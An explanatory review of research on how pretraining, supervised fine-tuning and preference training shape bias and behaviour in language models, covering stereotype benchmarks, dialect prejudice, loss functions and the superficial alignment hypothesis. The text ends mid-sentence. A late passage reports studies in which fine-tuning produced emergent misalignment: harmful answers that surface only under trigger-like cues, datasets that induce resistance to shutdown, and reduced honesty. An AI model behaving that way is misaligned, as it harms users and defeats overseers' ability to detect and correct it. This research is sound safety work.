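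They used two sets of sentence pairs. A revised version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs covering ten types of bias. One pair compares "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same sentence about young people. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 examples on race, profession, gender and religion. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher log-probability per byte of text. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference.

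The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, which took about 1.9 million training steps to pretrain.

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% | 38.4% |
| 10,000 steps | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% | 46.3% |
| 130,000 steps | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% | 50.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% | 53.2% |
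| End of midtraining | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 53.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| After DPO | 59.9% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| Finished model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% | 57.9% |

Yahia and colleagues report that the model acquired its bias within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. Almost two thirds of the total rise in the bias score had happened by step 10,000, about 0.5% of the way through pretraining. The model kept getting better at language after the bias score levelled off. Its perplexity on the final words of short narrative passages fell from 6.6 at step 130,000 to 4.8 at the end of pretraining.

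Fine-tuning did not change the overall score. The race score fell by about four points and the nationality score rose by about five, but the nationality score is based on only 216 pairs, so ten pairs account for the whole rise.

The untrained model in the first row of the table preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence in 79% of the religion pairs, so the test can show a preference that didn't come from training. The scoring rule may explain this. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so sentences with longer tokens score higher. If "Muslim" and "Christian" are one token each, the sentence with "Christian" scores higher because the same penalty is spread over three more bytes.

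For this reason, 50% is a poor baseline for some types of bias. The final religion score of 44% is 23 points above the untrained model's, though compared with 50% it looks like a mild preference for anti-stereotypes. By contrast, Pythia 1B's gender score barely changed, from 57.8% before training to 58.4% after it, so most of its apparent gender bias was present before training.

To connect the scores to the corpus, Yahia and colleagues calculated PMI for the words in each pair from a sample of the training text. They then tested whether the model showed a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a stronger stereotyped association in the text, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. In both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, there was no correlation at the start of training, but it was consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards. In the finished base models, it was positive for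 most types of bias, and in OLMo 2 it stayed fairly stable through fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that the models learn stereotypes along with the rest of the language, but it is a correlation, unlike the result of planting "China" in news summaries.

### Changing the seed or the text

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order in which it reads the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap is 14 pairs. The model closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, so developers can't reduce bias by picking a good seed.

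They also compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens chosen in a different way. The table gives the change in the overall bias score, in percentage points, for some of these choices.

| Change to the pretraining text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from the Dolma 1.7 corpus | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Remove Flan, a set of tasks with answers, from Dolma 1.7 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
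| Keep the best 10% of a mix of Falcon and Common Crawl web text | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| Keep the best 10% of the DCLM-Baseline web corpus | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| Keep the most educational 3% of DCLM-Baseline | −7.2 | −1.9 |

Removing Reddit made almost no difference overall, though many people would expect it to be a major source of prejudice. The removal moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Stereotyped associations are apparently spread across many kinds of text. This is compatible with Bender and colleagues' argument, since the same groups may be over-represented in every large English web collection.

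The third and fourth rows come from the same quality classifier, which raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus and lowered it for another. Some of these changes may be noise, because the comparison includes only one training run per choice of text. In the Pythia experiment, two runs with different seeds typically differed by one or two points, and the 1.8-point fall is within that range.

The strict educational filter produced a much bigger drop, from 59.2% to 52.0%, which Yahia and colleagues barely discuss. This drop is the most extreme of 25 results, and the StereoSet score fell far less. Even so, it is the best sign in the study that selecting text can reduce this kind of bias.

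### Inside the model

A stable score could hide a change in how the model arrives at it. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change with **activation patching**, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They measured the average difference in log-probability per token between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, in three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save its internal values.
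2. Run it again with random noise added to the word for the group, such as "Italy". The preference usually shrinks.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved value, and see how much of the preference returns.

The share that returns is

(restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

In OLMo 2 1B before fine-tuning, the normal difference for gender was 0.241. Noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the value for the group word at the first layer raised it to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the lost preference.

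The base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B gave similar results at each layer. The team then patched values from each base model into its fine-tuned version, and the reverse. At the first layer, the share that returned differed by at most 0.024 from ordinary patching, so the two versions seem to represent the stereotypes in interchangeable ways.

Fine-tuning changed these models very little, which makes the swap less surprising. The typical cosine similarity between the parameters of the base and fine-tuned versions was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The swap is also less surprising because a value from the first layer reflects little more than the word itself.

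After fine-tuning, the size of the preference changed by −8.9% to +14.1%, depending on the model and the type of bias. Only three of the nine changes were clearly different from zero, and all three were increases.

The noisy runs also show a weakness of sentence-pair tests. In OLMo 2, 60% of the gender preference remained when noise obscured the group word. The noise may not have erased the word completely, but part of the preference probably has nothing to do with the group. If "lazy" is more common than "diligent", a model will favour the sentence with "lazy" whatever the sentence is about.

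### Does debiasing belong in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning left the models' sentence probabilities mostly unchanged. They conclude that effective debiasing requires changes to pretraining and that developers should not rely on fine-tuning, but their evidence covers only fine-tuning that did not target these stereotypes.

Users see a model's answers to their requests rather than those probabilities, and fine-tuning is meant to change the answers. A model could assign a fairly high probability to the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and still not produce it when someone asks what Italians are like.

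The team also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test with right answers. For example, the model reads about a janitor and a scientist and is asked which of them failed classes in high school. If the text doesn't include that information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. But early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, and the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models favoured particular answer letters, even after fine-tuning. A model that always picks B will look unbiased if the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over A, B and C.

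The wording of a prompt also affects how often a model chooses a stereotype. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (Kazi, Inani and colleagues, 2025) turned StereoSet items into multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. When the prompt didn't mention stereotypes, GPT-3.5 chose the stereotype 37% to 48% of the time, depending on the type of bias. When the prompt asked which option was a stereotype, it chose correctly 61% to 82% of the time. Recognising a stereotype is different from preferring it, and a low score on either can simply mean that the model misunderstood the question. For example, BERT, a much older model, picked the unrelated option 74% of the time under one prompt.

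The case for pretraining also needs evidence that changes to pretraining reduce bias. The 25 text selections provide little such evidence, apart from the educational filter. All of the models scored between 52.0% and 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and between 59.3% and 63.7% on StereoSet.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to fine-tune different base models on the same data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Most are not social biases, but they include stereotyping.

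Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one that adds irrelevant information. For example, a model has to decide what share of a budget to allocate. The second prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model then chooses higher shares, it has an anchoring bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic effect.

The researchers used two base models: OLMo-7B, which is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, and T5-11B, which is normally fine-tuned on Flan. They fine-tuned each model on both datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. To save computing time, they trained only a limited set of added parameters. They then treated each fine-tuned model's scores as the coordinates of a point and checked whether the points grouped better by base model or by fine-tuning data.

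Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by fine-tuning data. The scores were 0.104 and 0.028, on a measure where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups. The pattern held in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

But 0.104 is a low score, so although the base model explains the pattern better than the fine-tuning data does, neither explains it well. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, so "pretraining" in this experiment includes every difference between the two base models.

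Fine-tuning had a large effect on the strength of the biases, as these scores for the original models show.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgments of valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgments of invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

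The base models had hardly any measurable bias on these tests. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent tendency that fine-tuning brings out. In support, most of the OLMo models kept their negative scores on the first two biases after training on T5's data, and most of the T5 models kept their positive scores after training on OLMo's. But a latent tendency is hard to observe directly, and a base model may score near zero only because it answers such questions badly. Someone who tested only the finished models could reasonably attribute the bias to fine-tuning.

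### Fine-tuning on opinions

Neither Yahia and colleagues nor Itzhak and colleagues tried to steer a model's bias through its fine-tuning data, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers, and rewrote each question in 25 ways. They then fine-tuned base models on this data, varying the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100%.

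If a model matches the first group on n₁ questions and the second on n₂, its agreement score is n₁ / (n₁ + n₂). A model that matches Democrats on 160 questions and Republicans on 40 scores 0.8. If 70% of its training examples had the Democratic answer, fine-tuning has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

All the models amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. Greedy decoding alone would produce some amplification, but it remained when the team used the full probabilities. The amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The preference also carried over, less strongly, to survey questions left out of training.

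The researchers then tried to remove a preference they had created. They started from 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each further on new mixtures.

- A second round of supervised fine-tuning reset every version. Agreement reached 0.5 when 40% to 60% of the new examples were Democratic, whatever the starting point.
- DPO on a balanced set left the models close to where they had started. Restoring balance in an extreme model required a clear majority of examples from the other side.
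- Some sequences with GRPO, which like Olmo 3's reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with its group's average, could not restore balance from some starting points with any mixture.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO is weak here because a model with a strong preference gives nearly the same answer every time, so the rewards in a group hardly differ.

These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can shift a model's leanings, since the right examples moved agreement across almost the entire scale. However, the preferences that the researchers removed had come from an earlier round of fine-tuning on the same questions. A stereotype learned from trillions of tokens may be harder to remove, especially in situations that the new examples don't cover. Preferences can also spread between models. When a fine-tuned model was used to train a smaller one, the smaller model picked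 up its preferences even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Fine-tuning that covers only obvious cases of prejudice could leave less obvious ones in place. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such prejudice appears in how models judge speakers of African American English.

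Their method, matched guise probing, shows a model a short text such as a tweet and asks what the writer is like, without mentioning race. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other "I am so happy". In one setting the two texts mean the same, so any difference in the model's judgment comes from the dialect. In another, more realistic setting, the texts also differ in content, and the results were similar.

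The researchers tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies that asked Americans about racial stereotypes since 1933. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. On average, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes those studies recorded.

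When asked directly about African Americans, most of the models were more positive than people in any of the studies. The contrast between responses to race and responses to dialect was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models trained with human feedback. Their strongest stereotypes were all positive when the question mentioned race but all negative when only the dialect indicated it.

The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. When they matched speakers to occupations, they associated the dialect least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke the dialect.

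Chatbots also give slightly worse answers to clumsy English, but a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't seem to explain the stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and artificially noisy text, and neither accounted for them. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" (about to), were enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

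Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback hides racism without removing it, and widens the gap between what models express openly and what they associate with the dialect. The negative associations in GPT-4 are strong evidence that such training doesn't remove the prejudice. But feedback can't be the only cause of the gap, because RoBERTa and T5 had no such training and showed it too. Possibly, people who write openly about race on the web often write carefully, while contempt appears in other contexts. A model that predicts text well would learn both. GPT-4 was the newest model in the study, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

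### Reversed gender bias

Fine-tuning may also reverse a bias. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o sentences written in the style of a young child, with spelling errors, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Seventeen pairs of sentences contrasted a feminine stereotype with a masculine one, such as ballet with football. Three control pairs stated the writer's gender. They repeated each request ten times and scored the answers from 0 (always following the stereotype) to 1 (always reversing it).

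| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the writer loved football and practised with a cousin called Michael, GPT-3.5 always described the writer as a girl. It named a girl in nine out of ten cases even when the writer had drawn himself as a boy. When the researchers asked why, its answers gave diversity as a reason in five of those nine cases.

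The test included no neutral sentences, so it can't rule out that GPT-3.5 tends to choose a girl whenever it is asked for a child writer. That tendency would make it seem to follow feminine stereotypes and defy masculine ones. All three models usually or always chose a girl for the sentence about liking blue, which is a weak cue to gender.

In a second series of experiments, GPT-4 rated whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

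| Act | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harass a woman | 1.00 |
| Harass a man | 3.34 |
| Sacrifice one person | 3.61 |
| Abuse a woman | 1.00 |
| Abuse a man | 4.20 |
| Torture a woman | 4.25 |
| Torture a man | 4.74 |

The small difference for torture could be due to chance. In a more detailed story about disarming a bomb, GPT-4 rated a woman's violence against a man 6.40 on average and a man's violence against a woman 1.75. But when Fulgu and Capraro asked it to rank the acts by how wrong they were, it didn't distinguish by gender and ranked harassment last.

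Fulgu and Capraro attribute these asymmetries to fine-tuning. They argue that web text would produce ordinary stereotypes, not reversed ones. They also report that the gap was large for abuse and harassment, which are central to debates about gender equality, but not for torture. People rarely judge this way. In one survey that Fulgu and Capraro cite, only 13% of respondents considered rape worse than homicide. They also cite David Rozado's finding that public chatbots lean towards liberal political views while base models do not.

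The explanation is plausible, but they tested no base model, and a chatbot's own account of why it chose a girl is weak evidence of the cause. GPT-4 may have rated harassing a woman 1 every time without making a moral comparison, because it had learned to reject any request that combines a woman with harassment or abuse, whatever the rest of the question says. That would still be an effect of fine-tuning, and it would explain why the bias disappeared when the model ranked the acts side by side.

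The reversal doesn't appear in every task. Fulgu and Capraro cite tests by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 was 250% more likely to associate science with boys than with girls.

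## What does supervised fine-tuning change, and what does it leave?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same log loss as pretraining but applies it to example answers, called demonstrations. If a good predictor reproduces the faults of its sources, it should also reproduce the strengths of better sources. The model is still imitating, so the result depends on the demonstrations.

### Marking the request and the answer

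An SFT example turns a conversation into one text, with special tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. For a prompt P and an answer of n tokens r₁ … rₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) · [ln p(r₁ | P) + ln p(r₂ | P, r₁) + … + ln p(rₙ | P, r₁ … rₙ₋₁)]

The supervised fine-tuning loss is the pretraining formula without the terms for the prompt. The model reads the prompt, but the loss doesn't depend on how well the model predicts it. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes this setup, and *Motif 3* (2026) still uses it.

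Developers vary the details of fine-tuning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The direct version trains on every assistant turn in a conversation, while the reasoning version trains only on the last turn and its reasoning. To train the reasoning version on earlier turns too, the team created up to five examples from each conversation, each ending at a different turn. The format can also switch behaviours on and off. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an empty reasoning block makes the model answer directly.

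After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model treats the user's text as a request, not as the start of a document. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain evolution. Given the same prompt, the fine-tuned InstructGPT began to explain the landing. InstructGPT had also undergone preference training, so the example doesn't show what SFT does alone.

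### Fluent answers to garbled prompts

The study of clumsy requests to chatbots could not show whether fine-tuning prevents models from copying misspellings, because it tested no base models. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared base and fine-tuned models on an unusual kind of input. A tokeniser always splits a given word in the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, a model that normally receives "cat" as one token could receive the same text as "c", "a" and "t", a split that never appeared in its training.

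Three fine-tuned models kept most of their normal performance when every prompt was split into single characters. On average across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 62.0%.

The base models produced near-gibberish. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear". At best, 32% of the words in their replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. Zheng and colleagues tested the models after each stage of fine-tuning, and much of the improvement came from the supervised stage.

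To find out which part of SFT mattered, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. After ordinary SFT, 79% of the words in its replies were on the list of common words. The model stayed fluent when the loss included the prompt, and when plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels replaced the chat markers. Without any markers, the share of common words fell to 7%. It was 18% when they kept the markers but replaced each request with the first part of its answer, so the model was again learning to continue a text. The model therefore needed real requests and a clear boundary before the answer, but the loss did not have to be limited to the answer.

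Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and fine-tuned models both treat oddly split words as misspellings, but that the fine-tuned model answers in clean prose while the base model continues in the prompt's style. Results for Llama-3.1-8B support this. The base and fine-tuned versions repeated oddly split words correctly in 91% and 92% of cases, but scored 48% and 56% at telling real misspellings from correctly spelled words with an odd split, where guessing would give 50%.

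This is good evidence that SFT separates the style of the answer from the style of the prompt. The evidence that the base models were imitating a bad speller is weaker, because their output was much worse than most human misspelling. Unfamiliar input may have disrupted them instead, though a complete breakdown is unlikely because they could still repeat the words.

The usual answer-only loss, which gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and answer tokens a weight of 1, may not be the best choice either. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, testing 35 weight settings on each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The usual weights never gave the best average score. The best weights improved the score by 6.55% on average, but by less than 5% in nine of the 15 combinations. Even these gains are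 probably overestimates, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best weights using the same tests that they used to measure the gain.

In many cases, training on the prompts alone also made a base model better at following instructions. This suggests that some of the benefit of supervised fine-tuning doesn't come from the content of the demonstrations.

### Does SFT only select a style?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the **superficial alignment hypothesis** that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

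"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, for instance, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. Most of the demonstrations were therefore some of the better writing on the web. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves, in a uniform tone.

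On 300 test prompts, raters found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised its score by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not help.

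Adding 30 conversations to the fine-tuning data raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%. The model is unlikely to have learned to converse from 30 examples, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

The experiment again showed that log loss is a poor measure of writing quality. During fine-tuning, the model's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while its own answers improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose when to stop training by judging the model's answers to 50 prompts.

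Developers now use far more data than this. A single training batch for *Motif 3* contains 33 million tokens, 44 times as many as the whole LIMA dataset. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, suggest why more data could help. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems with worked answers. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

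That result weakens LIMA's evidence, because judges who compare whole answers may reward a helpful style even when the answer is wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew.

Better accuracy after SFT does not necessarily mean the model has gained a new ability. The Olmo 3 base model solved nearly every grade-school problem at least once in 16 attempts, so fine-tuning may mainly make a model more reliable at using methods it already has. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility, writing that models may improve their reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively".

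Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis more precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by asking how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task with the help of a given model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. If a very short program is enough, nearly all the information needed for the task was already in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, so the researchers searched for short programs, whose lengths give an upper limit on it.

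The models tested had not yet been through midtraining. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, but enough to specify what kind of answer to write. With a 151-kilobyte program the score was 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

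Fine-tuning makes good performance much easier to reach. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score. After the full fine-tuning process, making the program larger than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. Part of this effect may come from the fine-tuning data, which included training problems for the same test.

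Vergara-Browne and colleagues think their results support the hypothesis, but the results do not show that fine-tuning changes only style. Full fine-tuning raised the best maths score they could get from SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

Some apparent gains in reasoning are gains in format. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two ways to use the same number of training updates when fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on demonstrations with long written-out reasoning. It tests the resulting models on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

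| Training | Correct | Answers that came to an end | Correct among those that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 examples, once each | 13% | 31% | 43% |
| 3,200 examples, 16 times each | 40% | 99% | 41% |

Repetition tripled the score, apparently by teaching the model to finish its answers. The last column doesn't prove that the two models reasoned equally well, since the first may have finished mainly on the easier questions. Still, the number of correct answers alone would have suggested a large improvement in scientific reasoning.

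### Faults in the demonstrations

SFT can bring out good writing only if the demonstrations are good. To test the effect of bad ones, Li and Sen damaged 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). They did this in one of three ways: replacing the right answer with a wrong one, adding typing errors to about 10% of the input words, or adding grammatical errors to the input, such as "a apple". The published study covers five models and four tasks. The figures below come from an earlier version with three models and three tasks, and show scores out of 100 on clean tests after training with 40% of the examples damaged.

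| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typing errors in the input | Grammatical errors in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Judging reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Answering questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Answering questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translating, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
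| Translating, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did by far the most harm, while typing and grammatical errors, which appeared only in the input, made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The loss covered only the answer, so the models were never trained to produce those errors, and the result does not show that misspelled demonstrations are harmless. The comparison shows that a fault matters much more in text a model is trained to imitate than in text it only receives as input.

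The scores with wrong answers are lower than they need to be. Even if 40% of the review labels are wrong at random, the right label is still more probable, so a perfect predictor with greedy decoding, which Li and Sen used, would make no mistakes. Qwen2 scored 57.7%, which is close to guessing, so it did not learn the true proportions, perhaps because it memorised individual wrong labels. The results are also erratic. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%, so small differences in the table mean little.

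### Losses that trust the base model

Even a good demonstration contains arbitrary word choices, and log loss produces the strongest updates for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This makes sense in pretraining, because the model has learned nothing at the start. By the time of fine-tuning, an unlikely token may instead reflect a mistake or an odd phrase in the demonstration.

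Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared log loss with losses that discount such tokens. They use the family

loss = (1 − p^α) / α

where p is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token. As α approaches 0, this becomes the log loss, −ln p. With α = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Just before the model converts its scores for the possible tokens into probabilities, training pushes up the score of the demonstrated token with a strength of p^α · (1 − p).

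| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push with log loss | Push with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Log loss has a gradient 100 times as large as the other loss for a token with a probability of 1%, but the two losses are almost the same for a token the model already gives a high probability.

Which loss worked better depended on how much the base model had already learned about the subject, which Li and colleagues measured by the average probability that base models gave to the tokens of the demonstrations before fine-tuning. Their puzzles used words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, a format that was rare in the models' training data. The table gives average accuracy for one model in each subject.

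| Subject and model | Typical probability before fine-tuning | Base model | Log loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In maths, log loss puts most of its weight on the few tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and training on these did more harm than good. Log loss that ignored every token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as 1 − p, reaching 38.2% with the same model. In the puzzles, nearly every correct token starts out unlikely, so a loss that gives little weight to unlikely tokens leaves the model almost nothing to learn from. The final version of the study, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, found the same pattern across 27 benchmarks in seven subjects.

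This resembles Kang and Hashimoto's proposal to drop training examples with a high loss, which hardly helped with hospital summaries. Discounting individual tokens is more precise because it keeps the rest of the example. But neither method can distinguish errors from facts the model doesn't know. If a base model gives a common myth a high probability and the demonstration corrects it, the correction will have a low probability, so the 1 − p loss would largely discount it. Li and colleagues tested accuracy on maths, medicine and puzzles, so their results don't show whether such losses would improve ordinary prose.

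### Side effects of narrow data

Flawed demonstrations can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. In earlier work, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice after being fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws. Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**. One explanation is that the model learns to write as a generally harmful assistant, not just as a bad programmer. This would fit with how a predictor uses any text as evidence about who wrote it.

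Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that adding good examples to the training data can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of a standard set of questions. The rate was 25.0% when they added an instruction to format answers as Python strings, which resembles the code examples. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code. Some of the harmful behaviour also remained on prompts with such cues when the model was trained on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code.

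Log loss may encourage this, because a model predicts a mixed dataset better if it uses the prompt to predict which kind of answer comes next than if it always writes the same kind. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

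Fine-tuning data can have unexpected side effects even when, unlike insecure code, it doesn't look bad. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was correct 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets deliberately, so their count doesn't measure how common such datasets are in practice. But they also cite Anthropic's finding, after it released Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model less honest.

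## How does preference training produce outputs better than the training text?

A model that imitates its demonstrations perfectly produces answers about as good as the demonstrations. No demonstration shows which of two answers the model might well write is worse, and preference training adds that information. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not state it as fact in half of its answers, as a perfect predictor of those people's writing would. Training on a comparison that ranks an answer correcting the misconception above one repeating it pushes the model to repeat the misconception less often.

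Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Most people can recognise a better summary than they would write themselves, so a model can learn a higher standard from raters than their own writing meets.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and its training assumes that the scores determine how often raters prefer answer A to answer B:

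P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% of the time if it leads by two.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of

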